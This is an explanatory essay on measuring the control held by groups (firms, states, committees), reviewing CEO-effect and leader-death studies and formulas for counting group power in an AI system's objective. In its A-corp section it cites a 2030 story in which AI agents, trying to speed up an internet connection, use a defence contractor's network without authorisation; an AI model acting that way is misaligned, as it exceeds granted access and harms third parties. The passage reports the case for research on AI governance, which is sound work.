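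Both views have some merit, because the company sells the tickets at those fares but nobody who works there chose them. Which figure is right depends partly on whether a sales manager can overrule the software on any given morning. If she can, the larger figure seems right even if she never does, because empowerment measures what an agent is able to do. If the contract forbids it, the company's control is much closer to 1 bit.

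### Reasons to treat a firm as one agent

Much of economics avoids these questions by treating the firm as a single decision-maker that maximises profit. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) describes the usual assumption that top managers are selfless and interchangeable, and that two firms with the same technology and markets will therefore make similar choices whoever is in charge.

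Firms have ways of getting their employees to mostly carry out the firm's decisions. Managers can give orders and dismiss people who ignore them. Contracts can tie pay to results, and budgets stop a department from spending money on plans that head office has rejected.

Kuipers adds that the checks inside a large corporation stop even a powerful founder from changing its priorities. His example is Apple, which dismissed its founder Steve Jobs in 1985. He argues that Apple could not have done this if it and Jobs had been the same agent. He allows that one could also describe the dismissal as the result of politics among senior managers. The case shows that Apple was distinct from Jobs, but not whether it was a single agent or a group of people in which one side had won.

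The law gives a for-profit company an official goal, though a loose one. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), a Michigan court held that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit. Kuipers concludes from later cases that directors may also consider employees, customers and the environment, as long as they can justify doing so by the shareholders' long-term interests. The directors of a ferry company, for example, could justify many different fares this way.

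### Conflicts inside the firm

Other economic models, called agency models, start from a conflict between owners and managers. Bertrand and Schoar explain that managers in these models can use some discretion for their own purposes, and that firms differ in how well they can control their managers. If the ferry company's manager earns more for running a larger fleet, she will want a second boat whether or not the route needs one.

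Departments can also have conflicting goals. Sales staff whose bonuses depend on passenger numbers will want a £5 fare, while finance staff whose bonuses depend on takings per passenger will want £20. Both fares lose the company £1,000 a day, but either of the fares in between would earn it £1,000.

Such a company still has 2 bits of control over its fare, the same as a united one, if its decision procedure settles the dispute. Conflicts of interest mainly affect which option a firm takes. They reduce its group control when they prevent it from deciding, or when staff who lost the argument don't carry out the decision. Staff who don't carry it out lower the capacity just as the farmers' unreliable keeper did.

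Competition can also make a divided firm look united. If there is only one fare at which a ferry can cover its costs, every ferry company that survives will charge it. A model that treats each company as a single maximiser will then predict the fare correctly, even if the company's directors disagree about everything else.

### How much chief executives change

Bertrand and Schoar tested whether top managers are interchangeable, so that a firm would carry on much as before under a new one. They studied about 600 large American firms and just over 500 top managers who had spent at least three years at each of two or more firms between 1969 and 1999. After allowing for each firm's usual behaviour, the year and changing conditions such as the firm's size, they looked for differences that followed a manager from one firm to the next.

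Their yardstick is adjusted R², the share of variation that a statistical model accounts for, with a deduction for the number of variables it uses. Adding the managers raised it for most of the things they studied:

| | Without managers | With chief executives | With all top managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 28% | 36% |
| Dividends as a share of earnings | 65% | 71% | 72% |
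| Interest coverage (earnings compared with interest owed) | 31% | 31% | 41% |

Firms don't hire at random, so Bertrand and Schoar don't claim to have estimated the managers' causal effect. A board that wants to expand may hire a manager known for buying other companies. The acquisitions follow her arrival, but the board in effect chose them by hiring her. Alternatively, she may have imposed her habits on a firm whose board was too weak to stop her. The same percentages could therefore reflect either a firm's control over its managers or its lack of control.

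Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades?*, followed 2,732 chief executives at 1,015 American firms from 1950 to 2009. They divided the variation in 18,467 yearly results among the year, the industry, the company and the chief executive, in that order. For return on assets, the shares were:

| | 1950–1969 | 1970–1989 | 1990–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 5.4% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
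| Industry | 16.1% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Company | 47.9% | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| Chief executive | 7.8% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| Unexplained | 22.9% | 46.4% | 46.7% |

A second method, designed for data in which executives belong to firms and firms to industries, gives chief executives higher shares, rising from 13.8 to 22.9 per cent. Quigley and Hambrick conclude that American chief executives came to be seen as more important partly because their importance had in fact grown.

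If returns follow a bell curve, the chief executive's identity gave no more bits of information about them in the third period than in the first. Someone who already knows the year, the industry and the company gains ½ log₂ [(C + U) / U] bits about the return by learning who the chief executive is. Here C is the chief executive's share and U is the unexplained share. The gain is about 0.21 bits in the first period, 0.15 in the second and 0.21 in the third. The chief executive's share of the total grew because industry and company accounted for less.

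### How much of the effect is luck

*How much do CEOs really matter?* (Fitza, 2017) defends a test Fitza first published in 2014. He kept the real firms and their chief executives but replaced the firms' results with random numbers. *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) reports that he found chief executives explained 17.7 per cent of the variation in the real results and 13.3 per cent in the random ones. He put the part that we can clearly distinguish from chance at between 3.9 and 5.0 per cent.

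Random results can seem to depend on the chief executive because most chief executives serve for only a few years, and the average of a few random numbers is seldom exactly zero. When Quigley and Graffin repeated the test without executives who had served a single year, chief executives appeared to explain 11.0 per cent of the variation in random numbers. Their data had 20,348 yearly results for 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 firms, or 2,228 more executives than firms. That many extra variables should absorb about 11 per cent of the variation in pure noise (2,228 divided by 20,348).

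Quigley and Graffin reply that adjusted R² already corrects for this. With the correction, chief executives explain 13.0 per cent of the variation in the real results and none of it in the random ones. The method for nested data gives 21.8 per cent for the real results and 0.1 per cent for the random ones.

Fitza answers that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of chief executives is almost indistinguishable from luck, whatever the method. The random numbers in his original test were independent, but real luck can persist from one year to the next. A few years of cheap fuel might coincide with one person's time in charge of the ferry company and make her look like a good manager. Correcting for the number of variables wouldn't remove this kind of luck, so Quigley and Graffin's reply is only a partial answer.

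Later studies haven't settled the matter. In *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, Hambrick and Quigley (2014) proposed a more precise way of describing each executive's circumstances, and their method gives a much larger CEO effect than the usual ones. Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023), in *The “CEO in context” technique revisited*, applied the method to a much larger American sample and generally confirmed the large effect.

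A harder test is to predict results that the model hasn't seen. *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* (Shimao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tried this with 1,245 firms and 1,779 chief executives over twenty years. Adding information about the chief executive to information about the firm didn't substantially improve accuracy, and close to a hundred alternative models gave consistent results. *Contextualized CEO Effect* responds that the effect can be detected in text that such models don't use. Adding written information about executives' backgrounds and their firms' situations raised the share of variation predicted in new data by 3.54 percentage points.

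Chief executives therefore probably affect their firms' results, but the effect is a few per cent at most under the stricter tests, and researchers still disagree about whether those tests are too strict.

### One person's influence and the firm's control

Even an exact figure for chief executives' influence wouldn't measure the firm's control. If five successive managers of the ferry company all charged £10, changes of manager would explain none of the variation in its profits, although each manager could have charged £20. The studies compare what different people did, whereas empowerment depends on what the company could have done under any of them.

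The percentages also depend on how researchers divide the credit between executives and firms. When Quigley and Graffin entered chief executives into the calculation before the year, the industry and the firm, the executives' share rose from 18.0 to 52.8 per cent, because whatever distinguishes a firm also distinguishes the people who have run it. The setting matters too. In Dessein and Santos's theoretical model, from *Managerial Style and Attention*, managers in complex environments allocate their limited attention in ways that magnify small differences in expertise, while simpler environments reduce those differences.

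We also can't treat 0.21 bits as a minimum for the firm's control, because it is mutual information calculated from records, without any intervention, and some of it may reflect luck or the state the firm was in when it hired the person. Other managers also exercise part of whatever control the firm has. *The relative importance of CEOs and non-CEOs over firm performance* (Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle, 2019) covers 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other top managers, and finds that the others matter too, though less than the chief executives.

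### Whether competition leaves only coherent firms

If real firms are sometimes divided, competition might still remove the divided ones. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, apply this idea to companies that humans would own and AI agents would run. They are concerned that courts couldn't tell which agent to hold liable for harm, since agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear. Their solution is a new kind of legal entity, the "A-corp", which could hold property and face lawsuits in its own name. They expect each A-corp to develop coherent goals, for these reasons:

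1. AI agents need resources to pursue any goal, and without computing power they can't run at all.
2. They would hold and use these resources through A-corps.
3. An agent in charge of an A-corp therefore has a strong incentive to share broad powers only with agents that have the same goals, and to give the rest narrow ones.
4. If it gives broad powers to an agent with competing goals, each will hurry to spend the money before the other does, and the company will fail.
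5. In the long run, the companies that remain will be those that pursue coherent goals.

Arbel and colleagues say that the same thing happens to human firms. But competition removes firms that run out of money, which need not be the incoherent ones. Before the rival arrives, a ferry company that consistently aims to carry as many people as possible will charge £5 and lose £1,000 a day. In another company, a faction that wants more passengers and a faction that wants higher fares might take turns setting the fare, at £10 and £15. That company earns £1,000 a day at either fare, so it survives even though its factions still disagree.

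Selection also takes time, and new companies keep appearing. If half of all new companies were badly organised and lasted one year on average, while the rest lasted ten, about one company in eleven would be badly organised at any moment. If the bad ones lasted five years, one in three would be. An AI company might fail faster, but it might also be quicker to set up.

Human firms offer only limited support for expecting every surviving company to have a single set of goals. Bertrand and Schoar found that managers associated with better performance were more likely to work at better-governed firms. This fits the idea that good organisation improves performance, but it also means that worse-governed firms had survived long enough to be among the large companies in their data. Arbel and colleagues also expect the lower-level agents in an A-corp to have goals of their own, as a stock clerk does.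 Their argument is convincing for companies whose top agents would loot them, since those companies would probably disappear quickly, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect unified goals in every company that survives.

The proposal would help with measurement even if companies weren't coherent. An act would legally count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, and whoever held the master key could issue narrower permits, such as one to spend up to $100. The list of a company's actions would then be almost as definite as a robot's, but it would omit acts that weren't signed. In the article's opening story, set in 2030, AI agents try to speed up a home internet connection and end up using a defence contractor's network without authorisation. An agent with permission only to look at nearby routers might do this without signing anything.

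## States and nations as a test case

In 2023, France passed a law to raise its retirement age from 62 to 64. "France" could refer to at least four things in that sentence. The government, meaning the president and ministers then in office, wrote the bill and used a clause in the constitution to get it through the lower house without a vote. The state is the lasting legal and administrative body that includes parliament, the courts and the pension offices, and its officials had to apply the law. The citizens are the people who legally belong to the state, and most of them opposed the change in polls. The nation is a people with a shared history or sense of belonging, regardless of citizenship, and it is hard to say what the nation did.

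Before we can measure anything about a country, we have to decide whether the group is a few dozen ministers, several million public employees or the whole population. With firms, the doubt was mostly about marginal cases such as contractors and shareholders.

### Which of the four can decide

A government usually decides by cabinet discussion or on a president's word. A state divides its decisions among several bodies. Its constitution assigns budgets to parliament, verdicts to courts and so on, and these rules together are its decision procedure. A state can also keep acting when its government barely can. After the election of June 2010, Belgium's parties took 541 days to form a new government. Meanwhile, the old ministers stayed on as caretakers, and officials kept collecting taxes and paying pensions.

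Citizens can decide something together only when the law gives them a way, such as an election or a referendum. A nation has no procedure of its own, even when it seems to be making a decision. In Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, eligibility depended on residence, so a Polish citizen living in Glasgow could vote but a Scot living in London couldn't. The decision therefore belonged to an electorate defined by law, not to the Scottish nation. The voters had at most one bit of control over the result, and if they had chosen independence, the Scottish and UK governments would have had to negotiate its terms.

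### Whether states are persons

Scholars of international relations constantly explain events by what states want and believe. Wendt (2004), in *The state as person in international theory*, reports that most of them, if pressed, will say that states are persons only in an "as if" sense. He thinks states really are persons, at least in the sense that they have intentions. He argues that the success of theories that treat states this way would be a miracle if state intentions weren't real.

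Wendt also collects objections to the view that a state's intentions are only those of its members. Two are also raised about other groups: a group can intend what no member intends, and its intentions can survive a complete change of members. A third is that the view is circular, because a state's members are its citizens, and nobody can be a citizen without a state. The fourth is that no individual can wage a war or impose sanctions alone. Finally, he says that an actor can intend only what it can control, and individuals can't control what a group does.

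The last objection assumes an answer to the question a measure of control is meant to settle. It is plausible for most citizens and officials, but much less so for a dictator.

Wendt thinks that a group can have intentions like a state's only if a central authority can impose binding decisions on its members, so he treats the European Union, which has institutions but is decentralised, as a mixed case. A 2005 reply, *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics*, doubts that any state is in practice the perfect corporate agent he describes, and says that such a state would be suspect.

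Wendt assumes that citizens are members of the state. In *Not in their name* (2019), Lawford-Smith questions this, along with the common view that the public in a democracy authorises and controls what its state does, so that the state acts in the public's name. She concludes that ordinary citizens are not culpable for their state's actions, but that the people who work in its public services are.

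Anyone measuring control has good reason to draw the line in roughly the same place. A tax inspector carries out the state's decisions, but a shopkeeper who pays the tax is mostly someone whose behaviour the state tries to influence. However, citizens take part in the state's decision procedure when they vote or sit on a jury, much as shareholders do in a firm's at a general meeting. It seems best to count citizens as members on those occasions and as part of the state's surroundings the rest of the time.

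### Three readings of the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, eventually withdrew the missiles. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) uses three models of how governments act to give different explanations for the choice of a blockade.

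His first model treats the nation as one rational decision-maker. Kennedy's advisers considered six kinds of response: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, an invasion, an air strike and a blockade. The blockade was firm without being an attack, and it left the next move to Khrushchev. If each response had reliably led to a different outcome, the United States would have had log₂ 6 bits of control, or about 2.6.

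In the second model, a government is a loose collection of large organisations that mostly follow their routines. Kennedy and many of his advisers at first favoured a small, "surgical" air strike on the missiles. The Air Force told him that it could not guarantee more than 90 per cent effectiveness, and its own plan called for up to 500 flights against targets all over the island. It had classed the missiles as mobile, so it assumed that only extensive bombing was sure to destroy them. In the second week, civilian experts found that moving the missiles would take six days, and the small strike became a real option. If Kennedy had ordered the small strike in the first week, he would presumably have got the large one. Two different orders would then have had the same result, like the two buttons on the rewired panel that lit the same lamp.

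The Navy had its own plan for the blockade. Kennedy ordered it to stop ships closer to Cuba, to give Khrushchev more time to think. According to most accounts, the Navy protested but obeyed. Allison infers from the time and place of the first boarding that the ships stayed on their original line, 500 miles out, though he admits his reconstruction is somewhat speculative. If he is right, Kennedy had a full bit of control over whether there was a blockade and none over its location.

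In the third model, a government's actions result from bargaining among officials and may be something none of them intended. On 4 October, officials agreed to send a spy plane over western Cuba. It did not bring back pictures of the missiles until 14 October, because the State Department pressed for a less risky option while the Air Force and the CIA argued over whose pilots should fly. Allison attributes the delay to organisations protecting their own areas of responsibility, but one could equally call it bargaining.

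We can therefore measure the same events in different ways:

| Model | Input | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| One rational actor | the nation's choice among six responses | one |
| Organisational routines | what each organisation does | one for each organisation |
| Bargaining | what each official says and does | one for each official, all depending on one another |

The best choice depends on the outcome. A single channel from the president's decision is reasonable when the outcome is whether the Navy stops any ships, but when the outcome is where it stops them, we would also need to look at the Navy's own plans.

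Allison points out that the first model should work unusually well for a crisis in which a few people decide under extreme danger. It does worse in other cases, such as the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The American commander had received several warnings before the attack, including one of war. Anyone who treated the United States as a single competent agent would have predicted that the fleet would leave the harbour and that planes would patrol the island. Instead, the Navy did on 7 December almost exactly what it had done the day before. Failed predictions like this weaken Wendt's argument that theories that treat states as persons work too well to be fictions.

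Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, conclude that all three of Allison's models need substantial reformulation. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, contends that even the revised edition of Allison's later book fails to explain the crisis. Readers who doubt the models as explanations can still accept that what the armed forces do can be quite different from what a president ordered.

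### Measures of national power

Political scientists tried to measure the power of states long before anyone defined empowerment. Jeffrey Hart's *Three Approaches to the Measurement of Power in International Relations* (1976) distinguished between measuring a state's resources, its influence over other actors, and its control over events and outcomes.

Influence is close to what the political scientist Robert Dahl meant by power in the 1950s: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Suppose a country persuades its neighbour to stop selling oil to an enemy. It has influenced the neighbour, but if the enemy buys as much oil from somebody else, the outcome is the same. Hart preferred to measure control over outcomes, partly because this allows for states that depend on one another or act together. Control over outcomes is also the closest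 of the three to empowerment. Measuring it requires knowing what would have happened if the state had acted differently, so most published figures measure resources instead.

The best-known measure of national power is probably the Composite Index of National Capability, from the Correlates of War project. It averages a country's shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. A country with 20 per cent of the world's people and 5 per cent of everything else would score 7.5 per cent. Since the scores are shares, one country's score can rise only if another's falls. But a country can gain control without another losing any, as when two countries each build flood defences on their own rivers.

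In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Michael Beckley argues that measures of gross resources exaggerate the power of poor, populous countries, because they don't deduct what a country spends on policing, protecting and serving its own people. China had a much larger economy than Britain in 1839 but lost the war with Britain that began that year. As a rough measure of the net resources left after these deductions, Beckley multiplies a country's total output by its output per person. If one country has a billion people who each produce £1,000 a year, and another has 50 million who each produce £20,000, their total output is the same, but the second country scores 20 times as high. Beckley finds that net resources predict the results of great powers' wars and disputes over the past 200 years better than gross resources do.

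The United States would have scored far higher than North Vietnam on both measures. At the height of the Vietnam War, it had more than half a million troops in South Vietnam, which it wanted to survive as a separate, non-communist state. It withdrew its forces in 1973, and North Vietnamese troops captured Saigon two years later.

The United States could still choose from week to week which bridges, roads and villages in Vietnam to destroy, so its control over what happened there, as measured by empowerment, was probably enormous. But like the person who could play with seven switches and reach none of her goals, it could not bring about the outcome it wanted with sacrifices its leaders and voters would accept. It also had weapons it never used, and a resource index includes the economy and armed forces behind them.

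Resource measures therefore give a rough estimate of what a state could use in a conflict. They are some evidence about who will win if both sides use what they have, but very little evidence about whether a state can lower inflation or teach its children to read. They also don't show who inside the state decides how to use the resources.

### When a leader dies

The most obvious candidate for controlling a state is its national leader. But leaders often lose office because the economy is doing badly, so simply comparing growth before and after a change of leader can't show how much they matter. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by looking at leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths should have nothing to do with the economy. It leaves out assassinations because their timing might be related to economic conditions.

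Their data cover 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Seventy-seven of them died in this way, and 57 of the deaths were usable. Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after it, leaving out the year of the death. In Mozambique, for example, output per person fell by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. One such case could easily be a coincidence, so they tested whether growth changed more around the deaths than it normally does in the same countries:

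| | Deaths | Variance of the change in growth (1 = normal) | p-values on two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 57 | 1.31 | 0.057 and 0.017 |
| Autocracies | 29 | 1.62 | 0.019 and 0.040 |
| Democracies | 22 | 1.00 | 0.460 and 0.106 |

Growth did not tend to rise or fall after a leader died, since some leaders had been better than their successors and others worse. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader who is better by one standard deviation adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, or 2.1 points in an autocracy. They found no unusual changes in growth five or six years before the deaths, which supports their method.

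Félix Houphouët-Boigny, president of Côte d'Ivoire for 33 years, said of his government, "There is no number two, three, or four." The study suggests that this may be close to true in some autocracies. The effect was strongest in the nine autocracies without political parties and was not detectable in the 15 that had them. In a state like Houphouët-Boigny's, measuring the state's control over growth may largely mean measuring one person's control. Wendt's claim that individuals can't control what a group does looks doubtful in such a state.

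The result for democracies is harder to interpret. Parliaments, parties and central banks may hold most of the control, in which case a new leader would change little. But like the chief-executive studies, the test can't detect control that successive leaders use in the same way, and democratic leaders may well act alike because they have to please the same voters. With only 22 deaths, the test could also have missed a real effect.

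Using a different method, Easterly and Pennings find in *Shrinking dictators* that leaders' effects are at least as large in democracies as in autocracies. They also find that average growth under a leader is a poor measure of that leader's contribution, especially in autocracies, where growth is more erratic regardless of the leader. The evidence for a difference between democracies and autocracies is therefore weaker than the evidence that some leaders matter.

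The effect is small in bits, even for autocrats. If growth and leader quality are both normally distributed, and successive leaders are unrelated, knowing how good an autocrat is gives about 0.35 bits (½ log₂ 1.62) of information about average growth over five years. This is better evidence of control than the corresponding figure for chief executives, because nobody chose when these leaders would die, but it is only a rough minimum for what the state can do.

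Jones and Olken also looked for changes in policy. Inflation changed after the deaths of autocrats, but trade and armed conflict showed no clear change. This may be because a ruler can instruct a few people to change how much money the central bank creates, while ending a war usually requires the enemy to agree. Wars are also rare, so the study might have missed an effect. In the poorest countries, leaders had no detectable effect on growth. Jones and Olken speculate that the institutions of these states may be too weak for their leaders to change much.

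### Whether anyone carries out the decision

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions, such as collecting the taxes that its parliament has voted for. It corresponds to the step between the farmers' vote and their pumps. A state's legal status is a poor guide to its capacity. Wendt gives the examples of Taiwan, which controls its territory but lacks recognition as a sovereign state, and Somalia, which had recognition when he was writing but had no government in control of the country.

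One current source is the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which rate more than 200 countries and territories and go back to 1996. Its score for government effectiveness combines many surveys and expert assessments of public services, the civil service, and how well governments make and carry out policy. This makes it useful for broad comparisons, but it depends on people's impressions, which a country's wealth may influence. It also mixes the quality of decisions with the quality of their execution, so a state that efficiently carried out a foolish policy might not score well, even though it had a lot of control.

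Chong, La Porta and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Letter Grading Government Efficiency* (2014). They sent ten letters to nonexistent businesses in each of 159 countries, all of which had agreed to return undeliverable mail. About 60 per cent of the letters came back, taking more than six months on average. This resembles the kind of intervention that empowerment requires, because the researchers sent the letters themselves and could observe what followed. But returning a letter is a routine task, so the results may not show how well the same state could vaccinate its population or close a border.

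Measuring a state's control requires knowing what people would have done without its orders, so even a perfect record of obedience isn't enough. Suppose a ministry tells schools to teach children to swim, and 90 per cent of the schools do. If only 10 per cent would have done so otherwise, the ministry has about 0.53 bits of control over whether a given school teaches swimming. If 90 per cent would have done so anyway, it has none. Measures of state capacity rarely include this comparison, so they can overstate the power of a state that orders what people already do.

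### Different evidence for different outcomes

None of these measures gives a state's control in bits, but each is useful for some outcomes:

| Outcome | Most useful evidence | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| What the law says | the constitution and voting rules | whether anyone obeys the law |
| Taxes paid, letters returned | state capacity | what would have happened without the order |
| Growth and inflation | leaders' deaths | policies that no leader tried, and control held by others |
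| Victory over another state | net resources | how far each side is willing to go |

Some outcomes that matter a great deal to a nation don't fit any of these rows. The Irish state has tried to revive the Irish language since the 1920s, including by making it a compulsory school subject. In the 2022 census, only about 72,000 of just over five million people said they spoke Irish every day outside education. The state has a decision procedure but apparently not much control over which language people speak at home. The people of Ireland could revive the language if enough of them started speaking it, but as a nation they have no way of deciding to do so.

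## Counting group power in an AI system's objective

An AI system that tries to preserve people's power must often choose between helping one person and helping another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies an assistant that serves one user while a bystander is nearby. If the assistant often picks actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's, the bystander can end up less empowered than with a different assistant. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention a preprint that found such losses in 27 to 56 per cent of its computer-generated test environments. When the user is a company, the bystanders are its employees, customers and neighbours. The designer then has to decide whether to count the company's own power and, if so, how to weigh it against theirs.

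Heitzig and Potham's objective treats only individual people as having power, although a footnote mentions a version that would count groups.

### Power as the ability to reach goals

The calculation starts with a person's capability for a goal, which is the probability that she would reach it if she pursued it, discounted for delay. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which her roof doesn't leak. If the world is already in one of them, her capability is 1. Otherwise it is a discount factor, slightly below 1, multiplied by the capability she can expect to have one step later. With a factor of 0.99 a day, a goal that she is sure to reach in ten days has a capability of about 0.90. The calculation uses a model of how she would behave, including her mistakes, and averages over what other people might want.

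Her attainment-based power combines these capabilities into one number:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

Here C(g) is her capability for goal g, and the sum includes every goal she might have, whether or not she has it now. If she can reach any of k goals with certainty, her power is log₂ k bits.

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes a person can reliably bring about. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different results in all, can reach each result only half the time. Her sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, so her power is zero. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because her choice of coin always determines which two results are possible.

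Heitzig and Potham prove that the exponent must be greater than 1 for power to increase whenever capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. They choose 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. Someone who can choose any of k outcomes scores log₂ k, while someone who gets one of the k at random, whatever she does, scores −log₂ k. In the full theory, they rule out negative scores for individuals by requiring that at least one possible goal is always already attained. They drop this requirement when they compare their measure with empowerment in one-step examples, and it is simplest to do the same for a single vote.

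### From one person to a population

The next formula combines everybody's power at a given moment:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum now runs over people, and ξ sets how strongly the objective penalizes inequality. If ξ is 1, someone with no power adds 1 to the sum and someone with 10 bits adds about 0.001. A smaller sum means a higher P, so the system raises P most by helping the people with the least power. The full objective also accounts for later times and uncertainty about the future.

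The 2026 paper does not set a value for ξ. Heitzig and Potham (2025) set it to 1 in an earlier version of the theory, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, to protect a person's last bit. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, so that the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the system takes away the first person's only choice, her term alone rises to 1. The second person's term stays above 0 however much power he receives in return, so the sum stays above 1 and P is lower than before. With ξ at 2, the system couldn't make up for the loss however much power it gave to three other people who started with 1 bit each.

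Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for P from a list of axioms. Under one of them, anonymity, it doesn't matter who has which amount of power. Under another, adding an all-powerful person changes nothing. The most important axiom for groups is individualism, under which P depends only on the power of each individual. This is a decision about what to count, separate from explanatory individualism. Someone who explains a rise in water charges by citing the company's decision can still think that an AI system should count only the power of people.

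The footnote suggests instead defining any group's collective power through its capabilities for collective goals, and making P depend on the power of every group. Heitzig and Potham don't develop this idea, but their formulas show much about how it would work.

### What a group's score needs

To calculate a committee's empowerment, we need to know only what its members can do and what would result from their actions. An attainment-based score also requires a set of goals for the committee and a model of how its members behave when the committee pursues each goal.

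Suppose a committee of three can have either of two goals, to pass a motion or to defeat it. Whichever goal the committee has, each member independently votes for it 80 per cent of the time. Without any discount for delay, the scores are:

| Rule | Success when the goal is to pass | Success when the goal is to defeat | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 89.6% | 89.6% | 0.68 bits |
| Unanimity needed to pass | 51.2% | 99.2% | 0.32 bits |

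Under majority rule, for example, the sum is 0.896² + 0.896², or about 1.61, and its logarithm is 0.68. This score reflects how hard it is for the committee to act, unlike the channel capacity, which is 1 bit under both rules.

However, the comparison depends on members voting for the committee's goal 80 per cent of the time. If they always do so, both rules give 1 bit. If they do so only 60 per cent of the time, majority rule scores −0.25 and unanimity −0.12, so unanimity looks better. At 50 per cent, the votes are unrelated to the goal, and the scores are −1 and −0.36. The chance of passing a motion is then the same as Coleman's power to act. If the members of the UN Security Council voted at random, the Council would score about −0.07, well above a majority committee whose members did the same. This is because the veto would make failure almost certain, and the formula gives a higher score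 to a predictable outcome even if the group has done nothing to bring it about.

It is also unclear what it means for a group to pursue a goal. For a person, we imagine that she wants something and leave the rest of the world as it is. For a group, we could imagine that every member wants the goal, or that the group has adopted it through its decision procedure while the members keep their own wishes.

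The farmers with the leaking dam, who could repair it only if they agreed on one of their three plans, show how much this matters. If we assume they all want the same plan, they can carry out any of the three or leave the dam alone, so their power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If we assume instead that each farmer holds out for her own plan, whatever goal we assign to the group, they can only leave the dam alone, and their power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits, even though the dam, the farmers and the rules are the same.

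Imagining that the decision procedure has adopted a goal works fairly well for a company, because we can ask what its staff would do if the board resolved to open a new route. It doesn't work for the twenty unorganised traders or for a nation, which have no procedure that could adopt one. If we imagine that all the traders want the same outcome, we credit them with the 20 bits that only a cartel could use. A designer who wanted to count groups would still need an account of which groups can have goals.

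Heitzig and Potham warn that the list of goals can also distort the score if some goals come in many more variations than others. For example, a firm's accountants could list a thousand profit targets and a single environmental one. If profit is a firm's only possible goal, the sum has one term, so the firm's power can't exceed log₂ 1, or zero bits, even if it makes a profit every year. As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham consider making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. For a firm, this would bring back the problem of deciding which outcomes are relevant, because even what its staff eat for lunch would count.

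### A firm with plenty of control and no success

Taking goals into account is still worthwhile, because a firm can have a lot of empowerment that is of no use to it. The person with the seven idle switches had this kind of control, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that, with enough switches or enough time, it can exceed useful control in empowerment by any amount.

A firm could be in the same position. Suppose an AI system runs a harbour and has to choose between two arrangements for the ferry company. Under the first, the company can sail at any of eight times, each meeting a different train. Under the second, it has to sail at midnight, when there are no trains, but it can switch each of nine quay lights on or off. The first arrangement gives the company log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment and the second gives it 9, so a system that maximised the company's empowerment would choose the second.

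If the company has eight possible goals, one for meeting each train, its attainment-based power under the first arrangement is also 3 bits. Under the second, its capability for every goal is zero, so its power is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity, which is the lowest possible score. Ordinary competition can have a similar effect. Once the rival ferry arrived, the company would lose money whatever it did.

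Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also study "goal revelation", which is how much an observer could learn about someone's goal by watching what happens. Goal revelation can never be greater than empowerment, but it can be high when nobody gets what they want. In their example, a person has two possible goals and reaches whichever one she pursues 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise she reaches neither. An observer learns 0.9 bits about her goal. If someone rewires the controls so that pursuing either goal produces the other's result, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never succeeds. Likewise, if a company's staff always did the opposite of what the board decided, an observer could infer every decision from the company's results, but the board would never get what it wanted.

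These are extreme cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with 50 situations to choose from. Every outcome was a possible goal for somebody, and no controls were crossed. Even so, empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same situation in only 57.8 per cent of the environments. A floor on goal revelation, which they calculate from attainment-based power, was highest in the same situation as goal revelation itself in 41.8 per cent. The simulations modelled individuals, but there is no obvious reason to expect closer agreement for firms.

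### Counting the same control many times

If P depended on every group, we would have to count a great many groups. Ten people can form 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty groups, including the ten groups of one, and each person belongs to 512 of them. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) defines the joint empowerment of several agents, which it describes as their collective empowerment if we see them as a single organism. It notes that this is an upper bound on the empowerment of each agent alone. The joint figure for a group therefore already covers whatever control each member has, so listing the members separately as well would count that control twice.

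Suppose each of the ten people has a switch for her own lamp and they have no other effect on one another. Each has 1 bit. If a group's goals are all the combinations of its members' goals, a group of three has 3 bits and a group of ten has 10. With ξ at 1, each individual adds a half to the sum in the formula for P, for a total of 5. Counting all 1,023 groups, including individuals as groups of one, raises the sum to about 56.7. Individuals then make up only 9 per cent of the sum and groups of two to five people make up 83 per cent, although each person still controls only her own lamp and most of these groups have never met.

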